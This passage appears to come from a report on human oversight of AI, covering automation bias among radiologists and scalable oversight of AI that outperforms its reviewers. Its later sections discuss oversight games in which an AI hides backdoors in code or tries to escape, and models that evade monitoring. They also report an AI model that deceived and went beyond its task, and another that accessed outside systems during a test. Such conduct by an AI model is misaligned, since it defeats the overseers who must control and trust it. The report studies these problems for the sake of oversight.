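Earlier research on radiologists had suggested that experience helps. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

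| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years of practice according to Inside Precision Medicine, resisted wrong suggestions best but still misclassified over half of the mammograms that came with them. The drops in the table overstate the harm from wrong advice, because correct advice probably raised the figures in the middle column. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

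Experience gave stronger protection in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

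An AI can also mislead reviewers by missing something. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports an experiment with 60 mammograms, including 14 with a cancer that the AI had missed. On those cases, radiologists working without the AI had 32% higher sensitivity than those who used it.

Reviewers may also judge a case correctly and then act on the AI's wrong answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and recommended what to do next. Even when they had classified an image correctly, they changed the patient's care to follow a wrong AI estimate 19.4% of the time. An organisation that tests only whether its reviewers judge cases correctly would miss these errors.

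Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, measured how much AI help changed the accuracy of 140 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays for 15 findings. On a 100-point scale of error, the effect on individual radiologists ranged from about 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. A formula that combined all three did no better. Those predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the others by 0.09. The AI's accuracy mattered more, since its errors tended to make the radiologists less accurate.

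A radiologist's accuracy without AI did not predict how much AI helped them either. Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of X-rays and the benefit of AI on another. When they used the same X-rays for both, a strong but false association appeared. Someone who does badly on a set of X-rays partly through bad luck will probably do better on the same set next time, with or without AI, so weak readers will seem to benefit most.

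Comparisons by years of experience avoid that problem but have other weaknesses. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more from AI, but many had only one reader at a given level. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of research on lung scans, found only one study that reported senior readers' gains separately, too little for a reliable comparison.

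Experience may not predict how much people benefit overall from AI advice, because experienced people resist bad advice better but also make less use of good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of doctors examining Barrett's oesophagus, a gullet condition that can lead to cancer, provides some evidence of this. In 16% of cases the doctors disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it, while non-experts were more likely to change a wrong answer to the right one after correct advice.

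However, experts do not always resist AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points in subtle cases of collapsed lung when they had AI help. The study concludes that experience alone is not a sufficient safeguard.

### Arbitration when an AI is the second reader

The best evidence on how reviewers treat correct AI findings comes from breast screening in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some centres use arbitration to settle a case only when the readers disagree, while others use it whenever at least one reader would recall the woman.

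Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if a Google AI system replaced the second reader. They used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, with records of who developed cancer within 39 months. They excluded about 4,400 women, mostly because the AI could not process their images, which left 45,602.

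For each woman, the researchers compared the original pair of human readers with a pair of the original first reader and the AI. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, two present-day readers decided together whether to recall the woman, making 8,732 such decisions in all. The arbitrators looked at the current mammogram and any earlier ones, then saw the opinions of the first and second readers. If the AI was the second reader, they also saw the boxes it had drawn around suspicious areas.

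The arbitrators were 18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers, all accredited to read screening mammograms. They had 3 to 36 years' experience, and each read at least 2,300 examinations a year. Only one had used AI before. The arbitrators had the power to overrule, but the pairs depended mainly on who was working at the same time, so an arbitrator did not necessarily outrank the original readers. The study therefore cannot show what seniority added.

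| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity to cancers that appeared between screenings (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity to cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
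| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

("Before arbitration" counts a woman as recalled if either reader would have recalled her.)

The middle two rows cover 371 cancers that NHS screening had missed or that were not yet visible. The human and the AI between them would have recalled 124 of the women with these cancers, compared with 51 for two humans. After arbitration, these figures fell to 31 and 21. Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's apparent advantage in finding cancers early.

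Overall accuracy after arbitration was about the same in both arrangements. Sensitivity across all 723 cancers was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing the second reader with the AI met the study's standard of being no more than 5 percentage points worse.

The second centre shows the arbitrators' skill most clearly, because every recall there went to arbitration. With the AI as second reader, the arbitrators upheld 166 of 182 correct recalls (91%) for cancers that the NHS had found at the original screening. They upheld only 15 of 63 correct recalls (24%) for cancers that emerged later, which is no better than the 25% of mistaken recalls they upheld. The arbitrators were very good at recognising cancers that other radiologists had seen, but they did not distinguish correct recalls from mistaken ones for the later cancers, where the AI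 had most to add.

### Why arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls

Across both centres, the arbitrators overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. For 13 of these women, the NHS had found the cancer at the original screening. Another 28 cancers appeared between screenings, and 52 were found at the next one.

Many of these decisions were reasonable given what the arbitrators could see. Specialists had marked the site of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women.

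| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, with no other boxes | 24 |
| The cancer, along with other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

In the last group, the AI was right that the woman had cancer but marked the wrong area. An arbitrator who examined the marked area and saw harmless tissue was right about that area. Even if the arbitrator had recalled the woman, further tests there might not have found the tumour. Misplaced boxes may also have distracted arbitrators from some of the other cancers. The overruled cases averaged 1.27 misplaced boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

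The 24 clear cases are the most likely to be real mistakes, but some may still have been impossible to recognise. For cancers that emerged later, the specialists knew where the tumour had eventually appeared and marked that place on the earlier image. The AI's box could therefore surround the right tissue before any radiologist could see a cancer in it.

The arbitrators also had information the AI did not use. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration with the AI as second reader. In about two-thirds of the overruled cases with earlier images, the arbitrators said those images had changed their decision. If a suspicious area looks the same as it did three years ago, it is probably harmless. As in content moderation, more information can improve decisions, but the earlier images may sometimes have led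 arbitrators to dismiss a slow-growing cancer.

The AI, however, gave the arbitrators little evidence to support its findings. It drew boxes without showing its confidence, so strong and marginal warnings looked the same. Warren and colleagues suggest displaying the AI's confidence and the type of abnormality, and using earlier images in its predictions. They also suggest telling readers which AI warnings turned out to be right, which would provide the feedback people need to develop skill.

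The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 cancers, but they also stopped many of its false alarms. Of the 3,124 women without cancer whom the AI would have recalled, they overruled it on 2,307 and upheld the recall of the other 817. They cancelled about 25 mistaken AI recalls for every correct one. If every correct recall would have led to an earlier diagnosis, overruling the AI did more good than harm unless missing an earlier diagnosis is more than about 25 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall. Some of the correct recalls would have led to tests on the wrong place, so the true threshold is higher.

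### More work for the people who arbitrate

Replacing the second reader with the AI raised the number of arbitrations by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. The other centre already arbitrated every recall, so its increase was smaller, from 2,558 to 3,125.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same system, simulated the AI's use at five NHS services. The number of ordinary human readings fell by 46%, while arbitrations rose by 60%. Total reading time still fell by 32% when each arbitration was counted as five ordinary readings.

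The staff who save time may not be the ones who do the extra work. Kelly and colleagues note that some services let radiographers read screening mammograms but not arbitrate. At those services, the AI would reduce the work of a larger group of staff and increase the work of a smaller one. Britain already has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to Warren and colleagues. A 60% increase in cases can overwhelm a reviewer who was coping comfortably before, as the earlier queue arithmetic shows.

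A service could raise the AI's threshold so that it flags fewer cases, or use the AI to decide how many radiologists read each case. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI also supported them as they read. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay (2026). The result met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but does not establish that AI reduced these cancers.

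### Senior readers and warnings that only the AI gave

The GEMINI study in north-east Scotland came closer to escalation in the strict sense, because it sent cases to readers chosen for their experience. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the process used for 10,889 women in 2023. Two human readers examined each mammogram as usual, and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI would have recalled her, two or three senior readers reviewed the case. These were drawn from a group of five, each with at least five years' experience.

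The senior readers reviewed 1,345 such cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Routine reading had found 106, so the total rose by 10.4%. In four of the 11 cases, an earlier reader had arbitrated without the AI's help and decided not to recall the woman.

The study cannot show how much of the gain came from seniority. The senior readers had the AI's boxes to guide them, could discuss each case, and had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes. Less experienced readers might have found the same cancers under the same conditions.

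Most of the reviews were very quick.

| Time spent on the review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

De Vries and colleagues take the speed as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. Over half of the dismissals were made because the area had not changed noticeably since an earlier mammogram, which can take only seconds to see. But hurried readers would also be fast. The three-year follow-up is not complete, so nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women whom the senior readers did not recall will turn out to have cancer. The London study had that follow-up, so it could reveal mistaken dismissals.

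At a stricter setting, the AI would have sent the senior readers 896 cases instead of 1,345 and still flagged 10 of the 11 cancers. In the study's main simulation, in which the AI also replaced some second readings, the total number of human readings fell by 31% if one senior reader reviewed each warning but only 19% if three did.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a much more selective warning system in Germany. Radiologists saw an AI warning in 2,233 of 260,739 examinations and accepted 1,077 of the warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 9% of the warnings led to a diagnosis, compared with 0.8% in Scotland. Reviewers' willingness to accept an AI's findings depends partly on how often it raises false alarms, so differences in acceptance rates between systems are weak evidence about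 the reviewers.

A more useful comparison is how the same reviewers treat warnings from people and from an AI. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI read mammograms from 54,991 women, and reviewers held a consensus discussion to decide whom to recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for cases that only one reader flagged.

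| Who flagged the case | Recalled after discussion | Recalled women who had cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | About 5 |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% | About 10 |

(The last column multiplies the two before it.)

The radiologists recalled women about a third as often when only the AI had flagged them, yet found twice as many cancers per flag. They seem to have demanded much stronger evidence before acting on the AI's flags. Recalling more of those women might not have found many more cancers, because the radiologists may already have picked out the few visible ones among the AI's flags. The researchers planned to check this by following the women the radiologists had not recalled.

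Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, also found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. The radiologists treated the predictions as unrelated to their own evidence, although both may reflect the same features of an image. Showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas giving them more information about the patient did.

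In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people responded too weakly to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident. The same person can therefore be prone to ignoring good advice on some cases and failing to check bad advice on others.

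### When reviewers know that the first reader was an AI

Whether to tell reviewers that a finding came from an AI depends on how knowing this affects how often they accept wrong findings and reject correct ones. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and made the final decision. For each woman, they saw the findings of a first reader, either an AI or one of five other radiologists. The researchers randomly chose who read first and whether to tell the second reader if it was an AI or a radiologist.

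Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew who or what the first reader was, and in 13.6% when they did not. The odds that a second reader would overturn a first reader's error were about twice as high if the error came from the AI. Second readers may have scrutinized the AI more closely, but its errors may also have been easier to spot. Some of its false alarms were boxes around normal tissue or coarse, harmless calcium deposits.

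The second readers also dismissed 13 correct findings by the AI but none by a human first reader. They knew that the AI had read first in seven of those cases but not in the other six, so this knowledge alone can't explain the dismissals. Most of the cancers were small or faint, and imprecise boxes or the AI's frequent false alarms may have made its marks less convincing.

Despite the extra corrections, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%, against 85.0% when a radiologist read first), because the AI produced more false alarms than the radiologists and the second readers did not remove them all. The error rates would differ in ordinary screening, where far fewer women have cancer and readers can consult earlier images.

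These radiologists corrected the AI more readily than they corrected people, while the Greek teachers corrected a harsh AI mark less fully than a colleague's. This may be because the radiologists had read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common errors, whereas the teachers knew nothing about their AI's reliability. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* gives some support to this explanation. In that experiment, 93% of participants warned that the AI made errors later reported noticing some, compared with 81.6% of those not warned. But reporting that errors occurred is easier than finding each one.

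If knowing an AI's weaknesses helps, then practice in checking its outputs might matter more than seniority. This would fit the experiment on code review, in which recent practice predicted success but years of experience did not. But the direct evidence is weak. Yu and colleagues found that previous use of AI tools was no better than years of experience at predicting who would benefit from AI. However, they measured the overall effect on accuracy, not how well radiologists caught the AI's errors, and they asked only whether radiologists had used such tools, not how much or whether they had learned from the results. Sossavi and colleagues had only four second readers, two of whom had used the AI before, and too little data to test the effect of experience.

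An organisation could test the idea by adding correct AI findings that people usually miss to the planted-error test, then recording how often each reviewer overruled those findings and how often they accepted the errors. It could then see which score improved with years of service and which with the number of AI outputs a reviewer had checked and later learned the truth about. To separate the effect of seniority from that of experience with the AI, the test would need some senior reviewers who are new to the AI and some junior ones who use it every day.

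## Layered oversight when the AI is more able than its reviewers

A reviewer who learns an AI system's typical errors may still struggle as those errors become rarer and harder to see. The assumption that senior reviewers are more skilled than the AI can eventually fail, because on some tasks the AI is more accurate than anyone in the organisation. Escalation then passes the case to someone who has more authority than the first reviewer but is still less able than the AI.

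### Tasks on which AI outperforms experts

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, with answers that nobody could look up or guess. A world expert would typically need up to a day to solve one. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, working alone with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

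At first its score was lower. The researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong because they differed from the experts' solutions. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own work, and Astra turned out to be right in every one of these cases. An organisation that treated the experts as the final authority would have overruled correct answers. Other physics tests have had similar trouble, since expert re-grading also exposed broken evaluations in Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*

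A more senior physicist would not have helped much. The problems ranged from fluid flow to gravitation, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. A head of department who had to approve all 50 answers would be working outside their speciality most of the time.

A Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026 tested the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of them. Generalist doctors did so in 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches, and in 22% when they couldn't, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (Park, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

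The study did not test the specialists or teams that would normally get a hospital's hardest cases. It was also a simulation, so it did not establish what would happen to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). The results suggest that a generalist should not overrule this system on a hard case merely because their own diagnosis differs, but they leave open whether a specialist should.

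An AI can be better at one task and worse at a related one. Chandra and colleagues found that agents were poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck. A senior physicist who cannot improve an agent's calculation may therefore still be the better judge of whether it was worth doing.

### What a less accurate reviewer can contribute

Suppose an AI gets 980 of 1,000 calculations right, and a physicist who works through them separately gets 900 right. If their errors are unrelated and they never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on 118 calculations. The AI will be right on 98 of those, the physicist on 18, and neither on 2. Using the physicist's answer whenever they disagree would raise the number of mistakes from 20 to 100.

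But the 118 disagreements include all 20 of the AI's mistakes, so reviewing those cases more closely could correct every mistake. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can therefore be good at finding cases that need another look, even if they are bad at deciding those cases.

The closer look worked in *TheoPhysEval* because the experts could recheck their calculations and find their mistakes. It would not have exposed an error that an expert and Astra had both made, since their answers would have matched. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their own solutions, which makes shared errors more likely. The method is also laborious, since solving all 50 problems again would take experts up to 50 days, while Astra's answers cost $116 in total.

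Many reviewers can only approve or reject an output. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Following the reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only if

*f* < *s* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

If the AI is wrong one time in 10, a reviewer who catches 90% of faults removes more mistakes than they add only if *f*, the share of correct outputs they reject, is below 10%. The limit falls to 1.8% if the AI is wrong one time in 50, and to 0.09% if it is wrong one time in 1,000. As the AI improves, a reviewer who used to reduce mistakes can therefore start adding to them, even if the reviewer is as accurate as before. If accepting a wrong output does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the limit is *k* times higher, so it can still make sense to let a fallible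 person block an AI's most dangerous actions.

### When checking is easier than producing

A reviewer doesn't always need to match the AI's ability, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes many attempts, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. A doctor might not think of a rare disease but could confirm it with a blood test once the AI named it. This is the main reason to hope that weaker reviewers can oversee a stronger AI.

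The advantage disappears when an answer gives the reviewer nothing to check. If an AI reports that a program has no security flaws, the reviewer must either search the whole program again or trust the report. The same is true of a scan that the AI calls clear. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on the legal control of AI agents, cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that human reviewers struggle most to keep up on tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify.

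Even when an answer can be checked, a better AI may leave subtler mistakes. In *TheoPhysEval*, some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 of the 50 problems, made errors that were harder to see. On one problem, it used starting values from a relevant paper it had found instead of those the problem specified. A reviewer who knew the paper could easily have approved the calculation because it looked familiar.

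Sometimes the reviewer cannot see the evidence even when the AI points to it. This may have happened with some of the cancers that the AI marked for the London arbitrators.

### Varying the reviewer's ability

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested how able an AI reviewer has to be. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, attempted 100 olympiad-style mathematics problems and got 52 right. Three models then each reviewed all 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. When a reviewer rejected a solution, it explained why, and Gemini revised its answer once.

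| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Gemini (self-review) | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Gemini rejected the most wrong answers, but it also rejected 35% of its own correct ones, and its 6-point improvement could be due to chance. The 12-point improvement with gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant. Llama accepted almost everything and changed no final answers, but it doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

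These reviewers could advise but not overrule. In the self-review, Gemini kept its original answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections and changed to a wrong answer after the other three. If the reviewer had been able to overrule Gemini, and all 18 rejections had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the final score would have been 43%, worse than with no review.

Llama and gpt-oss-20b both come from different model families than Gemini, but Llama failed as a reviewer, so a different family is not enough to make a reviewer useful. Llama's failure also suggests that checking a solution takes some of the ability needed to produce one, even if it takes less.

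The experiment was a small pilot with one model writing the solutions. The difference between gpt-oss-20b and self-review (64% against 58%) could be due to chance. To stay within a usage limit, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they could have missed errors in earlier steps. Of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, 16% were unreadable and were counted as approvals. All the problems had numerical answers, and reviewing a proof or an essay may need different skills.

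### Measuring an AI with a judge that is no better

An organisation also needs to know how often its AI is right. True labels, which record whether individual answers are correct, can be expensive. It is cheaper to have an AI judge mark thousands of answers and to correct for the judge's bias with a small number of true labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most evaluation systems either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections that ignore how often the judge wrongly passes or fails an answer.

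Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the AI it evaluates, no correction for the judge's errors can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

Suppose, for example, that an AI answers 90% of questions correctly, and an organisation wants to estimate that figure to within 2 percentage points. Without a judge, it needs about 860 true labels. With unlimited verdicts from a judge, it needs about 860 × (1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. All three judges in the table give the right verdict on 90% of answers.

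| What the judge does with 100 answers, 10 of them wrong | True labels needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Approves all of them | 860 | 0% |
| Misses 5 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones | 690 | 20% |
| Rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones | 480 | 44% |

The judge that approves everything is as accurate as the AI, so a judge can score 90% without catching any errors. The best of the three rejects 20 answers, but half of those are right, and establishing that requires true labels. A judge that rejected all 10 wrong answers and only 2 right ones would save much more, cutting the number of labels by about 80%.

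The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong and that the organisation labels a random sample of them. The organisation could save more by labelling a larger share of the answers the judge rejects, but it would still have to label a sample of the approved ones to find out what the judge missed.

The limit also depends on whether "no more accurate" refers to answering questions or to marking answers. If a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing the AI's answers with its own, its verdict is right exactly when its own answer is right, so a judge that is worse at answering is also worse at marking. When checking is easier than answering, a judge could mark the AI's answers more accurately than the AI produces them, and the limit would no longer apply.

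The same reasoning applies to human reviewers. If a company audits its AI by asking a senior person who is no more accurate than the AI, that person's verdicts can't replace most of the true labels. The company may still have to wait for real outcomes or pay for laboratory tests, however senior the reviewer is.

### Chains of overseers

Another proposal is a chain of overseers. A person or a trusted model oversees a slightly more able AI. Once that AI has passed, it oversees a still more able one, and so on. Each overseer then faces only a small gap in ability.

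Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well this might work. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent that is trying to defeat it. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the opponent's score in a game is *d* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

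1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

An overseer who is 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. For each game, the researchers measured how scores rose with the models' general ability. They then calculated the chance that a whole chain with the best number of steps would succeed if the last AI was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
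|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two AIs argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the disguised player in a group, working with other overseers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate has to be read against a baseline of 50%, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The chance that oversight succeeds generally falls as the last AI in the chain becomes more able.

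Adding steps makes each one easier because the ability gap is smaller, but it also means that more steps have to succeed. The table below applies the researchers' formula to an AI that is 800 points above the first overseer, assuming that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. It compares a game that favours neither side with one that gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equally able opponent.

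| Steps in the chain | Success if the game favours the overseer | Success if it favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

More tiers help only when the overseer has the easier task, and only up to a point. In the example, the overseer's advantage raises the best chance of success from 1% to 33%. An organisation would therefore gain more by making faults easier to detect than by adding another tier.

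The direction of the results matters more than the exact percentages, which depend on strong assumptions. Engels and colleagues treat the steps as independent and assume that an AI becomes a trustworthy overseer once the AI below it wins against it. If an early overseer missed a fault that later models shared, the whole chain could fail. The researchers also instructed the models to act as opponents in simplified games, and those models are now old.

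The games also describe an AI that is trying to defeat its overseer. An AI that only makes honest mistakes should be easier to check, since it has no reason to hide them. But organisations can't always assume that an AI is honest, and *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they watch.

### What the top tier can use instead of better judgement

If the most senior reviewers can't judge the AI's work better than the AI can, they need evidence that doesn't depend on their own skill. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) recommends making checks mechanical wherever possible and having people make the final decision only on the few changes that alter a design decision or an agreement between parts of a system. In one experiment, *Tiered Agentic Oversight* put the most able model in the first tier, which fits this division of work.

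**Computer-checked proofs.** The strongest kind of mechanical check is in mathematics, where an author can write out every step of a proof in a language such as Lean so that a small program can test it against the rules of logic. The program needs no mathematical insight and works the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its models. About 45% came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

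People had to check the remaining 400 or so manuscripts in the usual way. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A proof checker will catch a wrong sign in the middle of a proof but may miss one in the statement of the theorem, because it confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written. A mathematician still has to check that the statement means what everyone thinks it means, but this can require checking one page instead of a hundred.

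Outside mathematics, reviewers can rarely prove that an AI's output is correct, but they can often test it. A company can run a program that an AI has written, and a laboratory can make a molecule that an AI has designed. The number of tests limits how confident they can be in the AI. If it passes 3,000 random tests without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that it fails less than about one time in 1,000 on tasks of that kind. To be equally confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

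Tests also miss faults they don't cover. In the Backdoor Code game, a backdoor, or hidden fault, counted as successful only if the program still passed its original tests. Anyone who relied on those tests alone would therefore have approved every successful backdoor.

A reviewer who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge its parts. One black hole problem in *TheoPhysEval* has four steps: find a paper that solves a similar problem in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, solve them by computer, and work out the answer from the results. Two of the weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, kept the five-dimensional formulas. A physicist could have caught this by reading the equations, without repeating the numerical work.

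Splitting work into parts for review can hide errors in how the parts fit together. On a set of linked problems, GLM made a sign error early and carried it through the rest, so the later steps could have looked consistent. False alarms also add up. If a reviewer checks 20 parts and wrongly rejects 2% of sound ones, about a third of the work that is sound throughout will have at least one part rejected.

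Someone who can't tell what an AI should do next may still be able to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the company's research models and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system is also designed to stop the models if it fails. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test.

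The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the model, so they exclude the time it takes to notice a problem. Noticing may be the harder part, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A company may also leave its oversight tools unused because of cost or negligence, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight an organisation achieves.

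### Release reviews at OpenAI

Release decisions show how authority and test evidence can work together. Under the approach in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model goes through one review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. The people in charge need tests that reveal dangerous behaviour and the power to refuse approval, but they don't need to be better than the model at science or programming.

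OpenAI used that power on GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not do so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its task without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

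In this case, people with authority acted on evidence that did not depend on their seniority. If a test shows a model deceiving its users, an executive can understand the result without being able to do the model's work. A test that finds no deception is much weaker evidence, because the model may be honest or the test may have missed the deception.

Tests of dangerous abilities have the same asymmetry. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That level requires stronger safeguards. An engineer who could never have found such a flaw can confirm that an attack works by running it in a sealed test system, but no single test can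 confirm that a model is unable to find one.

It is hard to know whether shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was the right decision, because nobody will see what would have happened after its release. An organisation that reviews its own work has a reason to pass it, as with the accuracy figures at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The company gave up a planned product, so its decision is more credible than an approval would have been.

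Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Moving the decision to a regulator would remove OpenAI's commercial interest, but the regulator would need the same test evidence and might understand it less well.

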